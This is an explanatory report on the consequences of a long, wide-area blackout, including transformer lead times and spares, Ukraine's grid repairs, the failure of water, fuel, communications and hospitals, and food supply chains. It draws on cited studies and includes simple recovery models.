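Workers build the core from thin sheets of electrical steel, an alloy of iron and silicon that magnetises with little energy loss and that few mills produce. They wind copper conductors wrapped in paper, much of it by hand, and fit the windings over the core. The assembly then spends days in an oven to dry the paper, which insulates badly when damp. Workers then put the assembly in a steel tank and fill the tank with oil. The factory measures how hot the transformer gets under load and applies voltage surges like those from lightning. If the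 transformer fails these tests, workers may have to take it apart.

The largest units weigh about 400 tons, and many others weigh 150 or more. Before shipping, crews drain the oil and remove the radiators and the bushings, the insulated sleeves that carry conductors through the tank wall. Most units travel by rail, often on a special car with the transformer slung between its two halves. The route has to avoid weak bridges and low tunnels, and planning and making the trip often takes weeks, according to *RecX*, an article by Stiegemeier, an engineer at the manufacturer ABB. A slow, many-wheeled trailer usually carries the transformer the last stretch by road. At the substation, crews may need to pour a new concrete base before they can reassemble the transformer, refill it with oil and test it again.

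Much of the delay in replacing a large transformer is the wait for a production slot. Ukrinform's *It takes year to manufacture and deliver new transformer, says DTEK* quotes the head of the power network in Odesa, Ukraine, as saying that a Ukrainian factory needed six to eight months to make a transformer in peacetime. His network's transformers are probably smaller than the largest American ones, but even if those take a full year to make, about 17 months of the average American wait of 128 weeks is spent in the queue. Parts can also cause delays. Patel (2026), in *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion*, reports two-year lead times for bushings, which a transformer cannot run without.

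### How the wait grew

Older studies usually estimated that replacing a large transformer would take 12 to 24 months. *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), by the National Infrastructure Advisory Council (NIAC), which advises the US president, reports that a utility could still get one within months in 2020. By 2024 the wait was two to four years, and one American factory was quoting five years. The US Energy Department's 2024 report gave a commonly quoted wait of 36 months and a maximum of 60.

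Average waits for transformers rose from around 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 in 2024, with a range of 80 to 210 weeks for large units, according to *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* by the consulting firm Wood Mackenzie. The firm's *Mind the gap* put the average wait in the second quarter of 2025 at 128 weeks for power transformers, ten fewer than in the previous quarter, and at 143 weeks for the step-up units that power stations use. POWER Magazine gives 144 weeks for step-up units.

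In May 2026, pv magazine (2026) cited analysts at the accounting firm PwC who put the wait for high-capacity transformers at up to four years. In November, *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026) reported lead times of more than two years. These numbers suggest that the wait has stayed between two and four years since 2024. They do not show that it halved within 2026, because some are averages and others are the longest quotes for the largest machines.

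Demand explains most of the rise. Between 2019 and 2025, American demand grew by 274 percent for step-up transformers and 116 percent for substation transformers, partly because of data centres. Power transformer prices rose by 77 percent over roughly the same period. POWER Magazine cites a Wood Mackenzie estimate that supply would fall 30 percent short in 2025. Wood Mackenzie's *US executive order banning Chinese bulk-power equipment* estimates a 15 percent shortage for 2026, with the worst shortfall among transformers of 100 megavolt-amperes or more.

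### The shortage ahead

*Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (Yao and Dvorkin, Johns Hopkins University, 2026) forecasts how much grid equipment the United States will need each year until 2030, both to serve new power stations and customers and to replace worn-out units. It then calculates whether there will be enough copper, steel and other materials to make that equipment. If demand grows quickly, transformer supply would fall 14.5 percent short in 2030, or 25 percent short if trade disruption also cut material supplies from less predictable countries by 70 percent. Copper would be the first material to run short, from 2027.

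The model shows no shortage in its main transformer category before 2030, but Wood Mackenzie already sees one. One reason for the difference is that Yao and Dvorkin used materials as a stand-in for factory capacity, because manufacturers keep much of their production data private. The model also allocates scarce materials to transformers first, so solar inverters and data centre equipment run short before transformers do. Dvorkin told Trapnell that transformer shortages are likely by 2030 even without the fastest growth in demand, but in the paper's slower-growth scenario, only transformers inside data centres run short. The forecast is more useful as a warning about copper than for predicting when waits will lengthen.

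New American restrictions could also reduce supply. Executive Order 14420, which President Trump signed on 26 August 2026, lets the Secretary of Energy block purchases of foreign-made equipment for the high-voltage grid, including transformers, relays and control systems. The secretary can block a transaction only after finding both that it involves a covered foreign supplier and that it poses an unacceptable risk, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *New Restrictions on Foreign-Sourced Power Equipment* (2026). China and Russia are among the covered countries, according to Orrick's *Executive Order Restricts U.S. Imports of Certain Bulk-Power System Equipment* (2026), and the detailed rules are due by 24 December 2026.

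American utilities have mostly avoided Chinese suppliers since an earlier ban, so Wood Mackenzie expects the order to affect data centres most. They had been buying large Chinese transformers to shorten their wait, and if they turn to other suppliers they will join the same queue as the utilities. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) justifies the limits partly by the danger that foreign equipment contains hidden means of remote access. Excluding such equipment could prevent some attacks but leave fewer suppliers to provide replacements after an attack. The order allows licences for purchases it would otherwise prohibit, which a government could use in an emergency.

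### Spares, sharing and a transformer built for speed

A utility with a compatible spare can skip the factory queue. But GAO's *Electricity Grid* (2023) found that the cost of buying and transporting large transformers keeps some utilities from holding spares. Stiegemeier adds that substations rarely have more than one spare, and that spares are often kept where an attack on the substation could reach them too.

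American utilities also share spare transformers. Under a scheme run by the Edison Electric Institute, their trade association, participating utilities must sell spares to a participant that loses a substation to terrorism, once the president has declared an emergency. An attack by people using AI might qualify, but a software accident probably would not. Another scheme, SpareConnect, helps utilities find one another's spares without these conditions, and a company called Grid Assurance stores equipment for its subscribers. There is no public count of American spares that are available and would fit where needed.

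In March 2012, the Department of Homeland Security, ABB and other partners tested the Recovery Transformer, or RecX, a spare designed to be deployed faster. Its three single-phase units, each rated at 200 megavolt-amperes, together replace one much heavier transformer. Each unit is small enough to travel by motorway. They convert between 345,000 and 138,000 volts, the most common combination among large American transformers.

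The drill began at a factory in St. Louis on a Monday morning. Trucks carried the units more than 900 miles to Houston by Tuesday evening, and crews then worked 12 to 14 hours a day to assemble them. The transformer was running on Saturday evening, 5 days and 10 hours after the start, and was still working in late 2015. RecX can come with its own base and does not need a crane for unloading, which saves time on site.

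The drill had a prepared destination, open roads and one set of transformers to install, whereas a real emergency could involve dozens of sites with no working telephones and little fuel. Stiegemeier also acknowledges that making a unit still takes several months, so the design helps only if someone has built the units beforehand.

A utility could instead take a transformer from a less important site. Many substations have two or more working side by side, and the rest can often carry the load if customers use less. The donor site loses its safety margin, so one more failure there could black out its customers. The transformer's voltages and impedance also have to suit the new site, and moving it can take weeks. Ukraine can reconnect retired transformers after upgrading them, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine to order 100 transformers to bolster energy infrastructure against Russia's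 attacks* (2023).

Engineers can also make do with fewer transformers by rerouting power. In 2013, gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a substation serving Silicon Valley, and the utility avoided a significant outage by supplying customers over other routes. Operators can also load surviving transformers more heavily in cold weather, when the air carries heat away faster. Yao and Dvorkin assumed that using this margin routinely would reduce the need for transformers by 10 percent, which cut their projected 2030 shortfall from 14.5 percent to 5 percent. If capacity is still too small, operators have to ration power.

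### What Ukraine has managed

The best evidence on replacing many transformers at once comes from Ukraine, where Russia has attacked the power grid since October 2022. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP 2023) reported that 42 of the country's 94 high-voltage transformers had been damaged or destroyed by June 2023. Transmission capacity had fallen by 45 percent, and outages had affected about 12 million people. Ukraine kept a national grid running even though the attacks damaged or destroyed a much larger share of its transformers than a solar storm would by most estimates.

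Much of Ukraine's recovery came from repairing damaged transformers. LIGA.net's *90% of power substations damaged by Russia restored* quotes the head of Ukrenergo, the grid operator, as saying that it had restored 56 transformers and had seven left to repair before the heating season. A transformer with a punctured tank or broken bushings may need weeks of work, while one with melted windings usually needs rebuilding or replacement. A current that overheats the windings could therefore leave a smaller share of transformers repairable than the attacks on Ukraine did.

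In October 2023, about a year after the attacks began, UNDP delivered the first two transformers that foreign donors had paid for. Ukraine had ordered around 100 by then, half from its own factories and half from abroad. Few of the domestic ones had been built because strikes had hit the factories. The foreign ones were to be stored in Poland and Romania, out of range, until Ukraine needed them. In February 2026, the head of the Odesa network told Ukrinform that delivery from partner countries still took almost a year because nobody stocks ready-made units.

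In Ukraine, Ukrenergo had also used up its emergency stock of transformers, according to NRW.BANK's undated list *UA energy infrastructure restoration needs*. To meet its needs and refill that stock, it wanted 11 single-phase units for 750,000 volts, 16 transformers for 330,000 volts and six for 220,000 volts.

The effects of having too few transformers were clearest in Odesa in March 2024. An executive at the energy company DTEK told S&P Global that all three substations supplying the region had been destroyed. Lower-voltage lines still brought in enough power for water, sewage and hospitals, but not for industry or households. Across Kharkiv and Odesa, rolling outages left residents with power for only six to eight hours a day.

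After two large attacks in late 2025, the energy analyst Oleksandr Kharchenko expected noticeable improvement in three to four days and full recovery in months, according to Media Center Ukraine (2025). Losses were worst where substations had no physical protection. Ukraine's crews have had to work under repeated attack and sometimes wait for others to clear unexploded munitions, neither of which would hamper repairs after a software failure. But they have also had neighbours with working grids, factories and ports, which a country in a continental blackout might not have.

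### A queue for 30 transformers and for 300

Suppose a grid loses N transformers and has S spares that fit. After a first wait of L years, factories deliver r replacements a year. If N is larger than S, the last replacement arrives after about

T = L + (N − S) / r

years. The table applies this to losses of 30 and 300, which roughly span the range between modest and severe estimates for a storm or a nuclear pulse. It assumes 20 usable spares. The delivery rates are illustrative, since nobody knows how much production a country could obtain after such a loss.

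| Case | First wait (L) | Deliveries a year (r) | Last of 30 arrives | Last of 300 arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities take an ordinary place in the queue | 2.5 years | 60 | 2 years 8 months | 7 years 2 months |
| Replacements get emergency priority | 1 year | 150 | 1 year 1 month | 2 years 10 months |
| Emergency priority, but only domestic factories can deliver, after six months without power | 1.5 years | 30 | 1 year 10 months | 10 years 10 months |

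If 30 transformers are lost, nearly all the delay comes from waiting for the first new ones to arrive. Ten more spares would eliminate that wait, and the last site would have a transformer within the weeks or months it takes to move and install one. If 300 are lost and the orders have an ordinary place in the queue, ten more spares would save only two months, while doubling the delivery rate would save two years and four months.

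These dates are for the last replacement, and most customers would have power much sooner. Utilities would send the first transformers to the sites where they would restore the most supply, and would ration power elsewhere. With emergency priority, half of the 300 sites would have a transformer after about 1 year 10 months. The formula also assumes that crews can install each unit as it arrives and that every unit fits its site.

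Emergency priority shortens the wait because factories can postpone less urgent orders, such as those for data centres that have not opened or replacements for old transformers that still work. The US Defense Production Act lets the government put urgent orders ahead of others, but it does not bind factories abroad. Wood Mackenzie expected imports to provide about 80 percent of the country's power transformers in 2025, so most of the extra supply would depend on foreign governments and manufacturers agreeing to help. Factories could save more time by building several copies of one design, even if the transformers suited each site less exactly.

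Materials would probably not limit replacement, at least at first. If each of the 300 lost transformers had a capacity of 300 megavolt-amperes, their combined capacity would be about an eighth of what the Johns Hopkins model projects the United States will need in 2030 under high growth. Diverting copper and steel from other equipment could provide enough material to replace them.

Reliance on imports helps if a blackout covers only North America, because factories in Europe and Asia would keep working. It becomes a serious weakness if those regions also lose power, as in the table's third case. The rate in that case, 30 a year, is a fifth of the rate with emergency priority, matching the share of supply that was not imported.

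A transformer plant needs electricity for its drying ovens, cranes and test equipment. It uses little compared with a city, so operators could supply it early from a reduced grid. Its suppliers are harder to restart. The steel mill, the copper works and the bushing maker may be in different countries, and each needs power and workers. If one of them stays shut after its customers have used up their stocks, r falls to zero, even if the transformer plant has power.

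## Water, fuel, communications and payments in the first weeks

When a grid fails, essential services switch to batteries or diesel generators until these run out, though some have no backup. The most detailed official study of what happens next comes from the German parliament's Office of Technology Assessment. *Hazards and vulnerability in modern societies* (Petermann, Bradke and colleagues, 2010) examined a blackout that covers several German states for at least two weeks. It concluded that within days the authorities could no longer supply the whole area with vital goods, and that it would be nearly impossible to prevent society from collapsing. The full study followed as *Was bei einem Blackout geschieht* (2011). The blackouts the researchers could draw on had lasted a few days at most, so their account of the second week is a projection.

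### The order in which services fail

Some services stop as soon as the power fails. *After the blackout in Spain and Portugal, is Germany prepared* (Müller, 2025) reports that millions of people in the two countries could not take trains or pay by card for most of a day in April 2025. Most filling stations stop too. The Bavarian civil protection magazine Brandwacht notes that very few in Germany have emergency power, so operators of critical services need to store their own fuel.

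Other services last until a battery or a tank is empty. *Forschungsprojekt TankNotStrom* (Altenbrunn, Böttche and colleagues, 2012), from a research project led by Berlin's fire brigade, found that critical generators usually run for 2 to 24 hours before they need more fuel.

| Service | Time it lasts without the grid | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Card payments and cash machines | None | Petermann and colleagues |
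| Filling stations | None, with few exceptions | Brandwacht |
| Pumps that lift sewage | Often none | Petermann and colleagues |
| Mobile networks | Minutes until calls overload them; batteries last only a short time | Petermann and colleagues |
| Emergency services' radio | 2 hours for digital base stations, 4 to 8 for older analogue relays | Petermann and colleagues |
| Tap water | A few hours at most in many places | Petermann and colleagues |
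| Hospitals | At least 24 hours by law in Berlin; 11 days in Britain | Altenbrunn and colleagues; Alexander and Pescaroli |
| German federal government networks | 2 to 3 days | Petermann and colleagues |

Most of these figures are more than ten years old, and practice varies. In Berlin, for instance, the digital radio stations are at police and fire service sites and share whatever backup power those sites have.

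### Communications and payments

A mobile phone can hold its charge for days, but it loses service sooner, when the backup batteries at nearby masts run down. Landlines fail even earlier, because modern telephones and routers need mains power in the home. During the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, the internet company Cloudflare saw traffic from Portugal fall by about half immediately and by 90 percent within five hours, while traffic from Spain fell by 60 percent and then by 80 percent. The first drop probably came from homes and offices losing power, and the slower one from batteries running down at masts and exchanges.

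Crews would have to charge thousands of batteries and fill thousands of fuel tanks to bring a whole region's communications network back on emergency power, which Petermann and colleagues call practically impossible. They expect the German army to need several days to deploy, and the emergency services' radio would have failed by then. The army's radios also cannot connect to it directly. Satellite phones, field cables and amateur radio could link crisis teams but could not serve millions of residents.

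The authorities would still have one-way channels. Millions of people own battery-powered radios, and vans with loudspeakers can tour the streets. After past disasters, residents have gathered at town halls and fire stations for news. Kircher and Sticher, two members of the Berlin project, suggest planning for this with "shining islands", lit places where people can find information.

The records of who owns what should survive, because banks, clearing houses and stock exchanges have emergency power and can move their work to an unaffected area. But payments would fail because customers could not reach their accounts, many of the bank branches that opened at first would close after several days, and cash would run short. In 2025 the Dutch central bank advised households to keep 70 euros in cash per adult and 30 per child at home, which should cover about three days.

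A continental blackout would leave banks with no unaffected area nearby, and an attack on software might also reach their computers, but payments are easier to replace than water or fuel. When Irish banks closed for about six months in 1970, people kept trading with cheques that nobody could cash. In a blackout, shops could give credit to people they knew, and a government could hand out food and fuel in exchange for vouchers. Both methods would work less well among strangers in a large city.

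### Water and sewage

A waterworks uses electricity to pump water from a well or river, treat it and push it through the pipes. Pumps also fill water towers and hilltop reservoirs, which maintain pressure by gravity for a while after the pumps stop. As the pressure falls, districts on high ground lose their water first.

How long the stored water lasts depends heavily on how people use it. A hypothetical city of one million normally uses 130,000 cubic metres a day and has half of that in its towers. If everyone cut back at once to 15 litres a day, the 65,000 cubic metres would last more than four days, or a little over two if leaking pipes lost another 13,000 cubic metres a day. But people who expect the taps to run dry fill their bathtubs. At 100 litres per resident, they would try to draw 100,000 cubic metres, more than the towers hold.

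Generators can keep some water flowing. Altenbrunn and colleagues report that Berlin's waterworks could continue at reduced output, with low pressure in the pipes. This is much better than no pressure, because dirty groundwater can seep into empty pipes through cracks. The utility then has to flush and disinfect the network before the water is safe to drink, even if power has returned.

Treatment chemicals run out more slowly. American design standards recommend storing 30 days' supply. Factories make chlorine by passing a current through salt water, so production would stop when the grid failed. Rationing water would reduce the amount of chlorine needed. At a dose of 2 grams per cubic metre, the city in the example normally needs 260 kilograms a day, but only 30 if each person gets 15 litres of water a day. A month's stock could then last more than eight months, although liquid chlorine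 products lose strength in storage.

Sewage causes trouble sooner. It mostly flows downhill, but pumps have to lift it where the ground is flat or the pipe runs too deep. Many of these pumps have no generator, and when they stop, sewage can back up and escape through manholes or basement drains. With less water going down the drains, sewage becomes thicker and blocks the pipes. Treatment plants usually have generators, but once these run out of fuel, operators have to release untreated sewage into rivers, which may supply drinking water to towns downstream.

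Toilets would then be blocked and people would have little water for washing, conditions in which stomach infections such as norovirus and dysentery spread within days. Petermann and colleagues also warn of fires. Households would cook and light their rooms with open flames while fire crews had little water, so a fire in a dense city could spread through whole blocks.

### Supplying water without the grid

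A person needs about 3 litres of drinking water a day. Relief agencies generally aim for at least 15 litres, which also allows some cooking and washing. Supplying a million people with 15 litres each would take 750 loads a day in tankers that hold 20 cubic metres. Supplying only drinking water would take 150 loads, which is difficult but possible for a city with fuel and clean tankers.

Emergency wells reduce the need to transport water. Germany had 5,200 of them at the time of the parliamentary study, or about one for every 16,000 people. If each yielded 6,000 litres an hour for 15 hours a day, they could provide 15 litres a day to 31 million people, more than a third of the population. Because these wells already exist, they could supply water within hours or days, but those with electric pumps need generators.

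A hand pump needs no fuel and, at 17 litres a minute, can supply 500 people with 15 litres each in about seven and a half hours. A city of one million would need 2,000 pumps, and groundwater shallow enough for them to reach. Few cities could drill that many wells in the first weeks.

Disinfecting water at home is quicker to arrange. People can boil it for a minute, leave it in clear plastic bottles in strong sun for six hours, or add two drops of plain household bleach per litre and wait half an hour. A litre of bleach contains about 20,000 drops, enough to treat 10,000 litres of water. None of these methods removes chemical pollution, and very cloudy water needs filtering first.

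Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues found in *Non Food Needs if Industry is Disabled* (2016) that even after a global loss of electricity and industry, nearly everyone's needs other than food, including water and sanitation, could be met in the short and medium term. Petermann and colleagues doubt that Germany could sustain its emergency water supply for long, mainly because it has too few mobile generators. They can both be right, because the simple methods work but require pumps, containers and bleach to be in the right places before people fall ill from drinking river water.

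### The fuel loop

Generators need diesel, and supplying diesel takes electricity at almost every stage. Refineries and pipelines need electricity to run. Depots use electric pumps to load road tankers, and filling stations use similar pumps to bring fuel up from underground tanks. Dispatchers need telephones, drivers need fuel to get to work, and suppliers need some assurance that they will be paid.

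Researchers disagree about how completely the fuel supply chain would fail. Kircher and Sticher expect a total failure because neither depots nor filling stations have backup power. Petermann and colleagues point out that depots mostly store petrol and diesel above ground, so gravity can fill road tankers and railway wagons. They think Germany's legally required oil reserves could meet emergency needs even in a long blackout. They are less sure about distribution, because officials would have to send tankers to the right places without telephones or a shared picture of the situation. Sticher (2011) expects fuel shortages and failing generators after two to three days.

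Berlin's preparations had gaps of this sort. Altenbrunn, Kaczmarek and Kircher found in *TankNotStrom*, the fire brigade's final report on the project, that only a quarter of the brigade's sites had their own backup power. The rest had a socket for a mobile generator. Fire engines refuelled at public filling stations, few of which could work in a blackout. The police were better off, with generators at most of their sites and their own fuel pumps. But nobody had explicitly arranged to refuel either service's generators in an emergency. The city's property managers normally checked the tanks during a monthly test run and ordered fuel when necessary, and the project could not establish whether this would work in a citywide blackout.

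The project's solution was to fit generators at fire stations and hospitals with sensors that reported fuel levels to a control centre over a radio network independent of the grid. Tankers would then follow fixed routes at regular intervals, supplying the most important generators first if there was not enough fuel for all of them.

A country with plentiful oil can still run short of fuel, as Venezuela did. Chatham House, a British policy institute, reports that the March 2019 blackout disrupted health care, water, public transport and oil production. Oil companies in most countries generate their own power on site, but much of Venezuela's oil industry relied on the public grid. Diesel was already scarce before the blackout, so the blackout did not cause all of the country's later fuel problems.

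### One city's diesel

A diesel generator burns roughly 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour, or about 6.5 litres a day for every kilowatt it supplies. The table applies this rate to an imaginary city of one million people. The fire station loads are in line with measurements in Berlin, where a generator of 30 to 60 kilowatts could run a station fully. The other loads are illustrative.

| Use | All services, litres a day | Priority services only, litres a day |
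|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 65,000 | 39,000 |
| Water supply | 19,500 | 9,750 |
| Sewage | 26,000 | 6,500 (pumping without treatment) |
| Telephones and internet | 19,500 | 6,500 |
| Care homes and dialysis centres | 19,500 | 13,000 |
| Fire, police and control rooms | 13,000 | 13,000 |
| Essential vehicles | 37,500 | 30,000 |
| Total | 200,000 | about 118,000 |

If the city's generators and vehicles have F litres in their tanks, use D litres a day and receive R, the fuel lasts

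t = F / (D − R)

days. Suppose the tanks hold 300,000 litres. With no deliveries, running every service would empty them in a day and a half. Ten tankers that each deliver 12,000 litres a day would extend that to just under four days. Seventeen tankers would keep up with demand.

These are averages. A generator with a two-hour tank stops after two hours even if there is plenty of fuel across the city, so the number of stops a tanker can make may matter more than the amount it can carry.

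If only the priority services were running, ten tankers would be enough, and a depot with 10 million litres could supply the city for about 12 weeks. Providing the same services to 80 million people would take 9.4 million litres a day, less than a tenth of the diesel Germany normally burns. These estimates exclude farming and food deliveries, which would compete for the same fuel.

### Hospitals and nuclear plants

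Hospitals would stay open longer than most other health services, so they would receive more patients than they could treat. Most doctors' surgeries and pharmacies would close on the first day. German law did not require backup power in care homes or dialysis centres at the time of the Berlin project, so many of their residents and patients would also have to go to hospitals. Dialysis patients in Berlin were over 60 on average. They typically need treatment three times a week, and each session uses more than 100 litres of purified water.

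Hospitals would try to discharge patients to make room, but could safely send home only those able to look after themselves. Insulin, blood and dialysis fluid would run short during the first week. Petermann and colleagues expect medical care to break down by the end of that week unless supplies and staff arrive from outside. British hospitals have more fuel in theory, but Alexander and Pescaroli note that few of their generators can run at full speed for long.

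Nuclear plants need power for cooling even after they shut down. A day after shutdown, a reactor that normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat still gives off about 15 megawatts, and after a week about half that. Removing 15 megawatts by boiling water would take about 500 tonnes of water a day. American plants usually have about a week's diesel on site, and one reactor's essential equipment might use a tanker load a day. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, an earthquake cut the grid connection, a tsunami then disabled most of the backup generators, and three reactors melted down within days. Since Fukushima, American plants have added portable pumps and generators, and two national depots hold more. Spent fuel in storage pools usually heats up much more slowly than fuel in a reactor, so operators have days or weeks to add water, though less if they have just unloaded a reactor. A long blackout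 need not cause meltdowns if diesel deliveries continue and reactors get high priority.

### What governments can keep running

If a government has arranged fuel deliveries in advance, it could probably keep hospitals, emergency services, some water supply and basic sewage pumping running for several weeks, and perhaps a few months. Without such arrangements, many of these services would begin to fail within two or three days. The estimate of weeks to months is a judgement, and it depends on the condition of the generators as much as on the supply of diesel. Many standby generators need an oil change after about 250 hours, or roughly every ten days of continuous running, and a site with only one generator has to shut it down for the change. Breakdowns would accumulate, and spare parts would have to come from suppliers who might also be without power.

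Even a little grid power would help far more than extra diesel. The generators in the example supply about 25 megawatts in total. A German city of one million uses nearly 700 megawatts on average, including its industry, so a grid that could deliver a twentieth of its normal supply could run every service in the table. Operators would have to send the power to those services and keep other customers disconnected, as they did in Odesa in 2024. That requires working switches and some control over local lines, though crews could do some of the switching by hand.

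The US National Infrastructure Advisory Council's 2018 report *Surviving a Catastrophic Power Outage* considered outages that last weeks to months and affect tens of millions of people. It found that such an outage would overwhelm existing national plans and resources. It recommended creating "community enclaves", where essential services share a site and a secure power supply so that people nearby can stay in their homes. Petermann and colleagues had earlier proposed testing a related idea, in which local generators, preferably renewable, would power small islands of essential public buildings without constant diesel deliveries.

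Britain rehearsed a national power outage in its 2023 Mighty Oak exercise. Planning documents that The Guardian described in 2022 assumed a worst case of about a week, with 60 percent of electricity demand met from the second day. Under that assumption, a city could rely on rationed grid power for most of the outage and would need generators mainly for the first day or two.

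## Food and supply chains when the power stays off

A large farming country usually has more food in its silos than its people could eat before the power came back, but a blackout makes it hard to get that food to them. Transport becomes a problem within days, and processing and storage within weeks. The next harvest suffers only if farms go without fuel, fertiliser and pesticides for much of a growing season, and the worst losses come a year or more after the power fails.

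### Moving the food that exists

Supermarkets hold a few days' stock and rely on computers to order more. Those computers can fail even when the power is on. In June 2025 a cyberattack led United Natural Foods, the main supplier of the American grocery chain Whole Foods, to shut down its ordering systems, and some shelves were soon empty.

Basic rations are fairly easy to transport. A kilogram of dry grain contains about 3,500 kilocalories, so 600 grams a day gives one person 2,100. A city of one million would need 600 tonnes a day, or 24 lorries carrying 25 tonnes each. If each lorry made a 500-kilometre round trip, together they would burn about 4,200 litres of diesel, less than 4 percent of what the city's priority services would need. The grain could go to 500 distribution points within walking distance of homes, each receiving 1.2 tonnes a day.

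Organising these deliveries would be harder than fuelling them. Officials would have to know which silos were full, get the owners to release the grain and direct drivers who had no telephones. Chile faced a similar problem in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike. The government used Cybersyn, a telex network that linked state-owned factories, to direct the remaining trucks to priority industries. *Networked Information and Industrial Output* (Edwards, 2026) found that this mainly benefited industries with state-owned firms, simple supply chains and military help with deliveries. The food and beverage industry needed the most coordination, but priority status gave it no measurable protection.

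Chile had electricity throughout the strike, and its drivers had chosen to stop work, so more people might volunteer in a blackout. But the strike suggests that food won't necessarily arrive just because a government makes it a top priority. Handing out sacks of grain from army lorries would probably work better than trying to restock every supermarket.

### Processing and storing it

A closed refrigerator keeps food safe for about four hours and a full freezer for about two days. On farms, chickens in a sealed shed can suffocate within hours in hot weather if the fans stop. Cows need milking every day, and farmers have to pour the milk away if the dairy cannot collect or chill it. Slaughtering animals early saves feed but produces more meat than people can preserve. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (Richards, 2025) conservatively estimates that the United States could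 store only about 30 percent of the calories in its livestock, even with industry working normally.

Grain keeps for months or years if it stays dry, but most people do not eat it whole. A hand mill that grinds 5 kilograms an hour produces 50 kilograms of flour in a ten-hour day, so a city of one million would need 12,000 of them to supply each person with 600 grams a day. Sixty tractor-driven mills, each grinding a tonne an hour, could do the same work. People can also boil whole grain if they have enough fuel and water.

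Much of the American stock is corn and soybeans meant for animals. Soybeans need thorough cooking to be digestible. People who live almost entirely on corn for months can develop pellagra, a disease caused by a lack of the vitamin niacin, unless they treat the corn with lime or eat other foods alongside the corn.

A blackout at harvest time can also spoil corn. Farmers often bring it in damp and dry it with gas burners and electric fans. Without the dryers, it can go mouldy within weeks. Farmers can leave some of it standing in the field to dry, but they risk losing it to storms and pests.

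### How missing parts stop a factory

A food factory with its own generator may still have to close if it can't get packaging or a spare part. In *Blackout and supply chains*, Ivanov (2022) calls the spread of a stoppage from firm to firm a ripple effect and warns that a long blackout can be fatal to production, logistics and retail.

Suppose a product needs n parts, each from a different supplier that nobody can replace quickly. If each supplier has a probability p of delivering, independently of the others, the chance that every part arrives is

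P = pⁿ

If a product needs 100 inputs and each independently has a 99 percent chance of being available, the chance of having them all is only 37 percent. Switching to plain food would avoid many of the shortages, because a sack of flour needs very few inputs compared with the dozens needed for a frozen meal.

Wartime Japan is an extreme example of output falling faster than capacity. By 1945 American submarines, mines and aircraft had cut off so many of its imports that refineries had no oil and steel mills had too little ore and coke. Bombing had destroyed many factories, but others that were still usable lacked raw materials.

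In *Global Industrial Disruption Following Nuclear War* (2024), Blouin, Jehn and Denkenberger measured this amplification by fitting a curve to seven historical disruptions. In *End time economics* (2026), Jehn gives the example of a nuclear war that destroyed about 3 percent of the world's industrial capacity, which would cut industrial output by 24 percent. The 2024 study's abstract gives a fall of 20 percent or more.

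In the formula above, a 3 percent loss of suppliers cuts output by 24 percent if each product needs about nine irreplaceable inputs. On the same assumption, a country that had restored power to 90 percent of its factories would produce only 39 percent of its normal output. That estimate is probably too pessimistic for a blackout, because engineers can choose to reconnect a factory and its suppliers together. Seven cases are also a weak basis for a general rule, and they involved physical destruction, whereas a software attack would leave most factories undamaged.

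Stocks of parts delay the effect of losing suppliers. After an earthquake and tsunami struck northeastern Japan in March 2011, the country's vehicle output in April was about 80 percent below its earlier rate. *Agent-Based Disruption Simulation on an Edge-Level Product-Annotated Supply Network* (2026) modeled a similar shock using data on which car-industry firms supply which parts. The five main Japanese carmakers each had between 294 and 484 suppliers in the stricken region, and each had at least a 94 percent chance of losing an input it could not replace.

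In the simulation, losses of production capacity grew fastest four to five weeks after the shock and reached 90 percent of their final level only in weeks 20 to 22. The shock disrupted 1,253 firms outside the region, 25 percent of them in a transatlantic trading bloc and 21 percent in one led by China. Real carmakers recovered sooner, resuming production at reduced volumes from mid-April 2011. The simulation is therefore better evidence of how far shortages can spread than of how long they last. It suggests some factories could close weeks after a blackout elsewhere had ended.

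Ordinary power cuts also disrupt supply chains, on a smaller scale. Manufacturing bears 36.8 percent of the supply-chain losses from power disturbances but produces only 12.8 percent of the value added by American private industry, according to *Measuring downstream supply chain losses due to power disturbances* (Thomas and Fung, 2022). Makers of nondurable goods, which include food, were affected most.

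### From shortage to famine

*Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain* (Blouin, Herwix and colleagues, 2024) models how hunger would develop as an outage went on. It uses a system-dynamics model, which tracks quantities such as stored food and how fast they rise and fall. The model links five systems that the food supply depends on: the electric grid, liquid fuels, the internet, transport and the human workforce.

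One study modeled two disasters in the United States. In the first, a cyberattack severely damaged the grid and repairs took weeks or months. Food consumption fell substantially, but there would probably still have been enough calories for everyone if people shared food equally. In the second, a high-altitude nuclear explosion cut off power across most of the continental United States and recovery took a year. That could lead to famine.

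A simple calculation helps to explain the difference. Suppose deliveries fall at once to a share m of what people need and then improve steadily, returning to normal after T days. The total shortfall, measured in days of food, is

D = (1 − m) × T / 2

People can cover a food shortfall from reserves if the reserves are large enough. *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled* (Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016) estimated that households, shops and warehouses worldwide hold about a month's food at crisis rations.

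People could run short of food even while silos are full, because deliveries may recover slowly. If deliveries start at 40 percent of need (an arbitrary figure) and take 90 days to recover, the shortfall is 27 days of food, which a month's reserve just covers. If recovery takes a year, the shortfall is about 110 days of food, and the reserve runs out after 54 days. Deliveries then provide only about 1,030 kilocalories per person a day, and they do not reach 1,700 until about day 249.

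Both this calculation and the hopeful result for the cyberattack assume that food is shared equally. Without sharing, a family with no stored food would go hungry in the first week, however much its neighbours had. Rationing would have to begin before most people saw the need for it, because it would be hard to make up later for what some households had already eaten or hoarded.

An AI attack that disabled control systems would be closest to the cyberattack case, provided crews could restore most of the power supply by hand. If the attack also disabled the software that warehouses and hauliers use, deliveries could stay low after power returned.

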